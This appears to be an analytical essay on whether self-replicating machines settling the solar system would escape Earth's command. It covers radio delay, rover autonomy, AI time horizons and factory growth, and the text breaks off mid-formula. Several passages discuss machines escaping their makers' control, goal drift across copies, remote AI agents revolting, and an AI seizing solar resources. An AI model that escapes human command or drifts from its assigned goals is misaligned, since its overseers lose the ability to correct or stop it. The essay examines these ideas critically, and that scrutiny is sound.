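# Self-replicating AI probes, radio delay and the colonisation of the solar system

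## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build a working copy of itself from the raw materials at its destination. Mathematicians, engineers and novelists have discussed such machines since the middle of the twentieth century. Many people call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. Most of the literature sends them to other stars. One line of argument brings them into the solar system instead, and concludes that the machines that settle the planets would slip from Earth's command and end up at war. It consists of five claims:

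1. Radio signals take so long to cross the solar system that people on Earth cannot run distant machines by remote control. The machines must be autonomous, which means that they choose their own actions for long periods without instructions.
2. The distances are so great, and lifting equipment off the Earth costs so much, that only machines able to copy themselves can settle the solar system.
3. Machines that think for themselves and multiply will escape Earth's command.
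4. Once independent, the machines on different worlds become rival powers.
5. The rivals fight each other, Earth and any other colonies.

Each claim takes the earlier ones for granted, so the conclusion is weaker than any single step. Someone who gave each claim four chances in five, supposing the ones before it true, would have to give the whole chain about one chance in three. (War could of course come by some other road.)

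The argument also shifts from remote control in claim 1 to command in claim 3, and the two are different. Remote control means that an operator watches what the machine does and corrects it as it goes. Command means that the machine still takes its purposes from Earth, obeys an order when one arrives, and stops when Earth tells it to. A submarine on a long patrol remains under its navy's command, for example, even though nobody ashore steers it. Delay could therefore make claim 1 true without settling claim 3. Getting from one to the other requires a further reason, such as the machines' intelligence, or errors that build up as they copy themselves.

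### How long a signal takes

The one-way delay is the time a radio signal takes to travel from sender to receiver, which equals the distance divided by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The Earth is on average 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so a signal takes about 8.3 minutes to cover that distance. The round-trip delay is twice the one-way delay, and it is the shortest possible time between asking a question and getting the answer.

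The planets circle the Sun at different speeds, so the distances between them keep changing. Mars is about seven times as far from Earth when it is on the opposite side of the Sun as when Earth passes between it and the Sun. Neptune is so far away that Earth's own motion hardly matters. The table applies the division to the nearest and farthest distances the orbits allow, in rounded figures.

| World | Distance from Earth (million km) | Minimum one-way delay | Maximum one-way delay | Minimum round trip | Maximum round trip |
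|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.36–0.41 | 1.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Mars | 56–401 | 3.1 minutes | 22 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Ceres (largest body in the asteroid belt) | 237–592 | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Jupiter | 591–966 | 33 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Saturn | 1,200–1,660 | 67 minutes | 92 minutes | 2.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
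| Neptune | 4,310–4,680 | 4.0 hours | 4.3 hours | 8.0 hours | 8.7 hours |

The speed of light sets these minimum delays, so better radios can't shorten them. An operator who watches a vehicle on Mars roll towards a ledge may be seeing a picture 22 minutes old, and the order to brake takes another 22 minutes to arrive. On the Moon the same exchange takes under three seconds. Claim 1 therefore has very little force on the Moon and a good deal at Saturn, so "space" is too broad a term for it.

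### How a machine can reproduce

Von Neumann began studying self-reproduction in the 1940s and lectured on it at the University of Illinois in 1949. He wanted to know how complex a machine must be before it can produce machines at least as complex as itself. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which was published in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

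There is an obvious difficulty. A machine that builds from a plan needs a plan of itself, and if that plan has to include the plan, it must contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann escaped the regress by dividing the work among four parts:

- a constructor, which reads any description and builds the machine it describes;
- a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
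- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not of itself.

To reproduce, the machine's controller first starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. This new body has no description yet and can do nothing. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description mark by mark. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new body and starts it. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to read and then as a string of marks to copy. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, which biologists established only after von Neumann had worked out his scheme.

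The scheme also shows where inherited change would come from. Von Neumann allowed for a further part that does everything apart from reproducing, which in a probe would be the surveying, mining and deciding. If an error gets into the section of the description that covers this part, the machine can still reproduce, and all its descendants carry the error. An error in the section that covers the constructor or the copier will more often end the line. Damage to the body alone is not inherited, because the offspring is built from the description. So the changes that survive tend to affect whatever the machine does besides copying itself, and that is presumably where a designer would have put its goals. Goal drift, meaning a change over time or over generations in what a machine tries to achieve, is therefore at least possible in principle. How fast it would happen is a separate question, and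 the version that von Neumann worked out in detail, a pattern of cells on a grid, is so fragile that most disturbances destroy it.

That grid version was also purely mathematical. Von Neumann had a more physical model too, but Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, notes that it needs a stockroom well supplied with finished parts. A probe on a moon of Jupiter finds rock and ice, so it has to make the parts before it can assemble them, and von Neumann's proof doesn't show how to make them.

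### From the lecture hall to the stars

Von Neumann seems never to have proposed sending his self-replicating machine into space. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), report no evidence that he connected such machines with interstellar travel, and they dislike the name "von Neumann probe" for that reason. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that a civilisation might send a physical messenger to other stars instead of a radio signal. Bracewell's probe did not copy itself. Freitas and Merkle trace self-replicating probes to 1974, when the computer scientist Michael Arbib imagined machines that reproduce each time they have travelled a set distance, so that they spread outwards as a sphere of constant density. Arbib immediately asked, "What if they start to mutate?"

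In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson, who credited the general idea to von Neumann, considered small self-replicating machines for exploring space. The version that became known as the "astrochicken" was to weigh about a kilogram and explore the solar system as far out as Pluto. Part organism and part electronics, it would leave Earth on an ordinary rocket, grow a solar collector to power an ion engine, feed on the moons and rings of the outer planets, and radio its findings back when it could. It is one of the few early proposals that fit the distances in the five claims, although it was meant for exploration rather than colonisation.

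Freitas's 1980 paper was the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating probe. He started from Project Daedalus, a design by members of the British Interplanetary Society for an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's Star, and enlarged it so that it could stop there and carry the equipment to build another. The fuelled ship has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it helium-3 and deuterium for its fusion engines. It cruises at about 12 per cent of the speed of light and arrives after about fifty years. It then orbits a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne seed factory, the initial equipment for building a larger industry.

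The case for self-replication, and much of the fear of it, rests on repeated doubling. Freitas calculated that the seed would take 390,000 years to build a new ship directly. Instead, it spends 500 years making more mining, refining and fabricating machines, until it has become a factory of about 346,000 tonnes, nearly 800 times its starting mass. Freitas and Merkle say the industry doubles in size every 53.7 years. The factory then needs another 500 years to build and fuel one ship. If it grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, it could in theory produce three ships every two years.

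Freitas did not claim to have a blueprint, and he assumed a roughly tenfold improvement in the technology of his day. The materials for about 55 per cent of the ship's mass without fuel were unspecified, so he estimated them from what American industry consumed between 1972 and 1976. The paper is more interesting for what it implies about command, because the seed carries a full description of the ship, the factory and itself. Each of its six memory stores holds a read-only copy. Two stores supply the computers in parallel, and a third settles any disagreement between them. Before a new ship leaves, the factory compares at least three of the old stores and writes the description to six new ones. These comparisons protect what is in effect von Neumann's stored description against the mutations Arbib discussed.

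It protects the description against decay, but a machine can change in other ways. Freitas expected the computer on the original Daedalus ship to vary "the operational goals embedded in its own software" during a voyage of 50 to 100 years, and thought that his own design would need a computer at least ten times as complex. The computers would send status reports home and deal with emergencies themselves. He wrote that each probe would become "an independent agent", and described this without alarm as part of how the mission would work.

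In the same year, a NASA summer study proposed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the proposal.

### Tipler's warning

Also in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous with an argument about aliens. A civilisation that could build self-replicating probes would need to launch only a few. The probes would reach the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams). Tipler estimated that they could fill the galaxy within about 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. Because no such probe has turned up here, he concluded that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that intelligent beings would see the danger in such machines and would not build them.

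Tipler also warned, according to Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, that the controlling program would need such high intelligence that it might "go into business for itself" and escape its designers' control. Bjørk adds that the machines use the same resources as people and might treat people as competitors and try to exterminate them. He also cites a 2005 review by Chyba and Hand for the possibility that self-replicating probes could evolve to prey on each other. Claims 3 and 5 had thus both been published in outline well before anyone had built such machines.

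In Tipler's argument, the machine escapes control because it is intelligent, and the length of the radio delay plays no part. *More Recent Developments*, a historical chapter on self-reproducing machines, quotes his claim in the same paper that such a machine would never become obsolete, because it "can be instructed by radio" on arrival and so build newer equipment than its makers had at launch. He therefore accepted sending it instructions with a delay of years. The two passages are consistent only if the machine keeps accepting instructions from Earth, which depends on its goals and hardly at all on its distance. If Tipler was right, his warning applies equally to a machine on Mars and one in a laboratory in California, so it doesn't support the idea that radio delay causes the loss of control.

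A later version of the worry concerns machines that redesign themselves. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) discusses whether a "Philosopher" probe, which designs and manufactures what it needs, could alter itself until it endangered its mission or, in the long run, its makers.

Turchin and Denkenberger do give delay as a cause in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which catalogues several dozen ways AI might bring about a global disaster. Under technical failures, they write that remote agents, such as the minds of robots on space expeditions, might revolt, "as constant control would be impossible". They add that the problem would be worse for a galaxy-sized AI, because its parts could communicate only slowly and an order from the centre might fail to end the revolt.

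This passage is a brief version of claim 3, with an AI in control instead of people. It comes from a discussion of a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge, which in this case is an AI that has already taken over the Earth. The concern is that the AI could lose control of its own outlying parts, much as people might lose control of their probes. The passage is only a few sentences long and gives no figure for how long a delay would have to be. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss wars between AIs under a different heading, where several AIs arise on Earth at about the same time and either share the world or fight until one of them, or a small group, prevails. They call such wars under-explored. Others, notably Émile P. Torres and Daniel Deudney, argue that people spread across space would themselves end up at war.

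### Hours against years

Much of this reasoning began with interstellar probes, and not all of it holds within the solar system. Freitas's target, Barnard's Star, is 5.9 light-years away according to *Daedalus 'Wardens' (Concept)*, so a radio message and its reply take almost twelve years. The same exchange takes 8.7 hours with Neptune at its farthest, about 12,000 times less than with Barnard's Star. With Mars at its farthest, it takes about 140,000 times less.

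Radio's speed advantage over ships is also much greater within the solar system. Freitas's ship takes about fifty years to make a journey that a radio signal makes in six. Voyager 2 took twelve years to reach Neptune, and its signals from there took about four hours to reach Earth. Faster ships would narrow that margin but not close it. If a machine at Barnard's Star changed its aims, its makers would learn of it six years later and could do little before the end of the century. Earth could learn of such a change at Neptune the same day, if the machine reported honestly or somebody was watching it through a telescope.

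The argument for copying is also much stronger for exploring other stars than for exploring the solar system. Bjørk simulated a search of the galaxy by eight probes that could not reproduce, each carrying eight smaller ones, and found that they needed 292 million years to cover about 4 per cent of it. In *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980), Valdes and Freitas found that self-replicating probes do better even for much smaller searches, of more than 1,000 stars at distances beyond 100 light-years. The solar system, with one star and eight planets, has few enough places to visit that probes would not need to copy themselves to reach them all. Claim 2 therefore has to rest on the cost of building industry there.

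Machines in the solar system would, however, have more reason for rivalry than probes at different stars. Those probes would each have their own sun and might never meet, whereas machines here would share one Sun and one stock of planets, moons and asteroids. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so at Neptune it is about one nine-hundredth as strong as at the Earth. Populations that outgrew the dim outer regions would have reason to move inwards, towards each other and the Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI with no interest in humanity that builds a shell of collectors around the Sun and leaves the Earth in its shade. Shorter distances therefore weaken the case for claim 3 but strengthen the case for claims 4 and 5.

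Being within reach of Earth also has both advantages and drawbacks. Builders can't inspect or repair a starship after launch, whereas people could send a second expedition to Mars within a few years. Freitas proposed a full test of his probe in the solar system first, so that engineers could find its faults. The drawbacks he named were that the test would take about a thousand years and that the machines would consume part of the solar system.

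## Does radio delay force machines in space to run themselves?

People on Earth can control a distant machine only if the task can wait for them. When something goes wrong, a report has to travel to Earth, people have to work out what to do, and their order has to travel back. If D is the distance, c the speed of light and T the time people take to decide, the earliest correction arrives after a time of

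2D/c + T.

If a task can't wait out the radio delay, a person or a machine on the spot has to handle it. So the first of the five claims, that delay forces machines to be autonomous, is true only of some tasks.

### Which tasks can wait

The table sorts a mining outpost's tasks by how long each can wait, in rough orders of magnitude. "Site" means a person or machine nearby has to decide, and "Earth" means people on Earth can.

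| Task | How long it can wait | Moon (round trip under 3 seconds) | Mars (6 to 45 minutes) | Jupiter (1.1 to 1.8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a grip or the pressure on a drill | Under a second | Site | Site | Site |
| Correcting the last stage of a landing | About a second | Site | Site | Site |
| Steering a slow vehicle without stopping it | Several seconds | Earth | Site | Site |
| Shutting down an overheating motor | Seconds to minutes | Site or Earth | Site | Site |
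| Choosing a route for a parked vehicle | Hours to days | Earth | Earth | Earth |
| Repairing a machine that has shut down safely | Hours to weeks | Earth | Earth | Earth |
| Laying out a mine | Weeks to months | Earth | Earth | Earth |
| Deciding what the mine is for | Months to years | Earth | Earth | Earth |

The columns for Mars and Jupiter are identical. A column for Neptune, where a radio signal's round trip takes up to 8.7 hours, would differ only for tasks that can wait longer than two hours but less than about nine. The large change comes between the Moon and Mars, and beyond Mars a longer delay mostly adds waiting time.

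Landing is the clearest case for local control. A spacecraft takes roughly seven minutes to fall from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground, and Mars is usually more than seven light-minutes from Earth. By the time controllers on Earth receive the signal that the descent has begun, the spacecraft has usually already landed or crashed.

The need for self-driving is less clear, because a rover can stop and wait for instructions. Soviet drivers on Earth steered two Lunokhod rovers across the Moon in the early 1970s. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, averages about 93 metres an hour when it picks its own way, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, a rover on the Moon would travel about seven centimetres in the time a radio signal takes to reach Earth and return. With Mars at its farthest from Earth, a rover there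 would travel about 70 metres, so a driver on Earth has to make it stop after each short move or let it steer itself.

### A jammed digger, 20 light-minutes away

Suppose a digging machine jams on an asteroid 360 million kilometres from Earth. It switches off its motor and sends a report, which takes 20 minutes to arrive. Engineers spend 20 minutes choosing a remedy, and their order takes another 20 minutes to reach the digger. Each attempt at a repair therefore takes an hour, and if the sixth succeeds, the digger has stood idle for six hours. Signals were in flight for four of those hours, so an engineer beside the machine who also spent 20 minutes on each attempt would have fixed it in two.

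The effect of the extra four hours depends on how often the digger jams. If it jams after every 24 hours of digging, it works 80 per cent of the time when controlled from Earth and 92 per cent with the engineer beside it. If it jams after every hour of digging, those figures fall to 14 and 33 per cent. A digger that jams once a month loses less than 1 per cent of its time either way, so a sturdier machine can take the place of a cleverer one. At Neptune, six corrections would take 54 hours, and a digger that needed them after every week of work would be idle for about a quarter of the time.

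The engineers can also save round trips by sending all their remedies at once. They might tell the digger to reverse the motor, back out ten centimetres if the motor still strains, try a lower speed next, and stop and report if nothing works. This cuts the lost time from six hours to a little over one. The digger chooses its next action without waiting for Earth, but only from a list that people wrote.

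Real recoveries on Mars are slower than this. Perseverance's drill presses two stabilisers against the rock, and drilling stops if they slip. Maimone and colleagues write that recovery often takes one or more sols (a sol is a Martian day, 24 hours and 39 minutes). A radio signal's longest possible round trip to Mars takes about 3 per cent of a sol, so most of the wait comes from T, the human part of the sum, and from the rover's daily routine.

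T also gives engineers a reason for autonomy unrelated to distance. The team that runs Perseverance's driving, arm and drill has had up to 60 engineers. At that ratio, a thousand machines would need up to 60,000. Nobody would staff a mine that way, but its owners would want machines that needed less attention even if the mine were on Earth.

### How people drive a rover on Mars

Human drivers have planned rover routes for 28 years, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers. The drivers study the terrain and the rover's condition, sketch a path of waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan to Mars. Engineers plan each day's activities in detail, but once the rover starts driving, "it's on its own", according to a NASA statement quoted in *NASA Now Letting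 Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* (Landymore, 2025).

Rovers now do much more of the work themselves. In 1997, Sojourner had to stop every 13 centimetres to check its surroundings. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could go half a metre between stops. Perseverance processes its images while it moves, as NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) explains. In 2023 it drove 759 metres to cross a boulder field about 520 metres wide. Much of the extra distance came from steering around rocks that did not appear in orbital images, so the drivers on Earth couldn't have planned those turns in advance.

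Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that the rover's navigation system, AutoNav, evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it travelled in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity took 14 years to reach. By December 2025 Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres, over 90 per cent of it autonomously according to Maimone and colleagues. Their breakdown shows that the rover covered 75 per cent of the distance in the mode that finds a way around obstacles, and 23 per cent following a path sent from Earth. The 90 per cent figure probably includes ground that the software assessed while the rover followed a path from Earth, so 75 per cent is the better measure of how much it steers itself.

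Even then, people set the limits and step in when the rover meets ground it cannot handle. Drivers mark zones that the rover must not enter, and engineers set the steepest tilt it may attempt. For two months in 2024 AutoNav could not drive, because the slopes exceeded its 16-degree limit or the rocks lay too close together. Engineers later changed the software and raised the limit. On another stretch the ground was so featureless that the rover could not track its motion, and two drives ended in faults. The drivers switched off the usual protection and told the rover to check for wheel slip every 20 metres instead.

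The planned drives are getting longer. Verma (2026) reports in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that Perseverance's odometer reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October 2026, the farthest any vehicle has driven on another world. The rover can now work out its position by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit, a job people otherwise do.

An AI model has also begun to do some of the drivers' work. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. Claude examined images and slope data from orbit, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote the waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

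The rover's drivers reviewed Claude's route plans and made minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. In one narrow corridor, for example, they had photographs from the ground that Claude had not seen, so they split the route more precisely. NASA JPL's statement that the AI planned the route "without the input of human route planners" is less exact. The engineers estimate that the method will halve the time it takes to plan a route.

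Claude did all this on Earth, so these drives provide little evidence about machines that run themselves far away. The AI reduced T but not the round-trip radio delay, 2D/c. Verma's team is also looking at using generative AI to propose how to steer AutoNav along the legs of a longer route.

### How long can an AI system work alone?

Navigation is one narrow job, but running a mine would take something closer to a general worker. The best-known measure of how long AI models can work unaided is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests them. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a horizon of 16 hours may finish a 16-hour task much sooner than a person would.

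METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. The suite has about 230 tasks, and each model typically attempts each one eight times and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. If H is the horizon and t the length of the task, the curve amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

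METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These measurements are noisy. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, ran from 5 hours to 66, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

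A working week sounds close to what a mine would need, but success half the time is a low bar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that such a graph does not address reliability. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 per cent success and about 4 hours at 80 per cent, which gives the curve a β of about 1. With the same β, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. This extrapolates well beyond METR's measurements, and the true curve may bend differently, but a long horizon clearly shrinks fast when the damage from failure calls for a higher success rate.

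The longer a system operates, the more likely it is to make a serious mistake at some point. A system with a 99 per cent chance of getting through each week without one would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through a year, and about a half per cent chance of getting through a decade. A mine can survive many mistakes, so it matters more whether the system notices them and can undo them. METR's tasks provide little evidence about that. By METR's own account, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a computer scores every task in the original suite, no task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalise a single error. In space mining, equipment wears out and some errors can't be undone, as when the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

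Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, and 35 per cent of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam is a critic of the forecasts, but his own adjustment to OpenAI's number raised it.

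AI agents are also inconsistent. On ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks, even the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Some of the new METR tests call for judgement. One asked AIs to design an evaluation for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding where to sink the next shaft seems closer to that task than to fixing a program.

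These measurements don't rule out machines eventually managing it. OpenAI's figure for the longer tasks was only 13 per cent in March. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months, before anyone has a mine in the asteroid belt.

Machines in the solar system may not need to handle every problem alone for years, as a probe travelling between the stars would. Hein and Baxter (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that today's space probes handle some trouble themselves but wait for orders when they meet something new. They argue that a probe at Alpha Centauri could not do this, since an answer would take more than eight years. A machine on Mars can wait. In January 2025 a wildfire near JPL halted Perseverance's operations for twelve days, and the rover resumed work afterwards.

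### Putting people closer

People on site could make the decisions that can't wait for Earth, instead of machines. Someone standing next to a jammed digger can see the rock that is blocking it and pull it out. Crews are expensive, though, because each person needs air, water, food, radiation shielding and usually a way home. That expense makes human crews a poor choice for many sites, but it is a separate reason from radio delay.

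The crew needn't land either. The astronomers Dan Lester and Harley Thronson argued in 2011 that the round-trip signal time between a person and a robot is what matters for exploration. If the delay stays near human reaction time, around a fifth of a second, an operator can feel present at a place without landing there. Signals between the surface of Mars and a station that keeps pace with the planet's rotation, about 17,000 kilometres up, make the round trip in just over a tenth of a second. The station's crew could steer a digger as directly as someone in the next room, without having to land and launch again. Some designs for lunar factories similarly rely on remote operators on Earth.

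Using a nearby crew to control machines works best where the machines are close together. At Jupiter, people on the moon Callisto could run machines on Europa, where the radiation would kill an unprotected person within days. Radio signals would take 8 to 17 seconds to make the round trip, which would slow delicate work. In the asteroid belt, a signal from a crew at one asteroid could take up to three-quarters of an hour to reach a digger on the far side of the Sun. A mining company with sites all round the belt would need many crews, or machines that can work without one for a while.

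For those scattered sites, it would be cheaper to work the way rover teams already do. People approve a plan and set limits, and the machine works within them, stopping to request instructions when something falls outside. This requires a machine that can stop safely. A parked rover can wait for days, but molten metal solidifies in a furnace that shuts down at the wrong moment, and a spacecraft can't pause during descent. Engineers would have to automate those processes more fully or design them so that they can stop.

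Relay satellites can fill gaps in radio contact, but they can't shorten the delay. A machine on the far side of a planet has no direct line to Earth, and about every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio for around two weeks. Relays can route signals around the planet or the Sun, though the detour is never shorter than the straight line. With Mars directly behind the Sun, a signal would take about 21 minutes on the straight path and nearly 27 through a relay 60 degrees ahead of Earth on Earth's orbit. A relay can still bring an answer sooner if the machine would otherwise have to wait hours for a direct line to Earth.

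### What can stay on Earth

The decisions that machines have to make on site are mostly about how to do the work. A machine can't wait for Earth to tell it how hard to press the drill, but decisions about how much metal to dig, and for whom, can wait for months. Some urgent choices also depend on priorities, such as whether to save the digger or the furnace, and thousands of these choices could add up to a policy that nobody on Earth approved. However, people can set those priorities in advance and check the machine's records the same day. Whether a distant outpost would obey new orders is a separate problem that would also arise with a crew of human miners.

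Radio delay doesn't give machines a reason to copy themselves either. A second digger built on the asteroid is as far from Earth as the first, and if it has the same design, it will jam in the same way. The Perseverance rover has steered itself for most of the 45 kilometres it has driven on Mars, but it can't make any of its own parts.

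## Does colonisation need machines that build copies of themselves?

The case for machines that copy themselves rests on the cost of freight. A settlement has to import whatever it can't make, and moving a factory by rocket is expensive. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, took $10,000 as the typical price of carrying a kilogram to low Earth orbit, and assumed that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles means launching about four. On those figures, launching a 100-tonne factory to the Moon costs $4 billion, excluding the lander and the factory itself, and radio delay doesn't affect that cost.

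NASA's 1980 summer study came close to the second of the five claims. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that replicating machines were probably "the only 'lever' large enough" to explore and use the material of the solar system. In one of their examples, a 100-tonne factory that doubled every year would spend 36 years building equipment to give Mars a thin breathable atmosphere. The equipment would then release 220,000 tonnes of oxygen per second for 60 years. Nobody could ship that equipment from Earth. But the study made its claim about "the more ambitious" projects, which don't include a base for a few hundred people.

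The study also described its lunar factory as remotely controlled. People on Earth would redesign later copies and send the changes by radio. A machine that copies itself can therefore still depend on people to direct it.

### What doubling does

If M₀ is the starting mass of an industry and T its doubling time, its mass after a time t is

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T).

A 100-tonne factory that doubles its mass every year reaches 3,200 tonnes after five years and 102,400 after ten. After 20 years it weighs about 105 million tonnes, roughly what the world's steelworks produce in three weeks, and it built half of that mass in the twentieth year.

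The result depends almost entirely on T, as the table shows for the same 100 tonnes.

| Doubling time | Mass after 20 years | Time to reach 100 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 105 million tonnes | 20 years |
| 2 years | 102,400 tonnes | 40 years |
| 5 years | 1,600 tonnes | 100 years |
| 53.7 years (Freitas's interstellar factory) | 130 tonnes | About 1,070 years |

Nobody has measured a doubling time for such a factory. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who set out the NASA design in detail, call one year a "trial replication time", chosen because it seemed credible. They also worked out a faster case, in which all the existing factories help to build the next one. N factories then need only 1/N of a year to build it, so the time to reach N factories is

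1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N years.

This brings the doubling time down to about eight months, and output passes a million tonnes a year within ten years.

Growth estimates for self-replicating machines are easy to get wrong. A 1980 workshop imagined an automated industry in the asteroid belt, called the Hive, that would start copying itself by 2040, take five years to make each copy and produce 1,000 new Hives by 2080. But forty years allows only eight doublings, which would give 256 Hives.

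Breakdowns slow the growth. If each factory still builds one copy a year but a tenth of the existing factories wear out each year, the total mass grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2, and after 20 years it is 38 million tonnes instead of 105 million. If half the existing factories wear out each year, it is about 330,000 tonnes. If a factory takes five years to copy itself and lasts only four, it wears out before finishing a copy, and eventually no factories are left.

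Space and power also limit growth. The NASA factory was a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. At 105 million tonnes, a disc built the same way would be 123 kilometres across, and its edge would have moved outwards by 18 kilometres in the final year. If new machines can work only at the edge, the mass grows with the square of the time and no longer doubles at regular intervals. Freitas and Zachary thought better internal transport could prevent this. The larger disc's roof would supply about 1.8 terawatts, around half the world's average electricity use. A doubling time for the Moon can't simply be carried over to the outer planets, because sunlight at Jupiter is about 27 times weaker than at the Earth, and the same factory there would need 27 times as many solar cells or would have to grow more slowly.

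### Closure and the last few per cent

Closure is the share of a machine's parts, by mass or by type, that it can make from local materials. Freitas and Zachary also apply the idea to energy and information, and ask whether a factory can power and direct its own copying without help. A factory could make all its parts and still depend on people on Earth for instructions.

To check the parts, engineers would take the factory to pieces on paper, down to the last screw, and ask whether it can make each one. Suppose it can't make drive belts. They add a belt-making machine, which has rollers and heaters, and some of those need further machines. If each kind of part brings in on average q new kinds, a list that begins with N kinds ends with

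N / (1 − q),

as long as q is less than one. A list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if q is 0.5 and to 10,000 if q is 0.9. If q reaches one, the list never ends. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so a complete set must exist, but Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small it could be. That is still true.

The factory must also make each part fast enough. If it can produce bearings for only half a copy a year, it takes two years to copy itself, however fast the other machines run.

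Raw materials are a further limit. Freitas and Zachary calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of copy. For one element, the figure is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the plant recovers. They took E as 0.93. An element that makes up 1 per cent of the machine but only 0.01 per cent of the soil therefore requires about 108 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The plant can extract the other elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest R sets the total.

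A machine using the 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The NASA factory, which uses 18 elements, would need 45. In each case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 per cent of the material, and nearly all the remaining soil would be dug to get the last tenth.

A self-copying factory needs more than the right elements. About a fifth of lunar soil is silicon, but making a chip takes extremely pure silicon, a nearly dust-free room and a long series of specialised machines. The Dutch company ASML's newest machine for printing patterns on chips weighs about 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as the whole NASA factory. Ball bearings need balls that are round to within a small fraction of a micrometre. The plant would also gradually lose its reagents, the chemicals that separate the metals. The NASA design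 used hydrofluoric acid, and fluorine is scarce in lunar soil, so the plant would have to recover almost all the fluorine it used.

These items are hard to produce, but most are light and therefore cheap to ship. Freitas and Zachary call them "vitamin parts" and cite studies of space manufacturing in which such parts made up 4 to 10 per cent of the mass.

### A colony that makes 95 per cent of itself

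Suppose a 100-tonne colony doubles its mass every year, making 95 per cent of each new machine by mass and importing the rest from Earth. It needs 5 tonnes of imports in the first year, 2,560 tonnes in the tenth and 2.6 million tonnes in the twentieth. At $40,000 per kilogram landed, freight alone costs about $100 billion in the tenth year.

Now suppose Earth can send at most 1,000 tonnes a year and the colony keeps no stockpile. If S is the yearly shipment and c the closure, the most the colony can add in a year is

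S / (1 − c),

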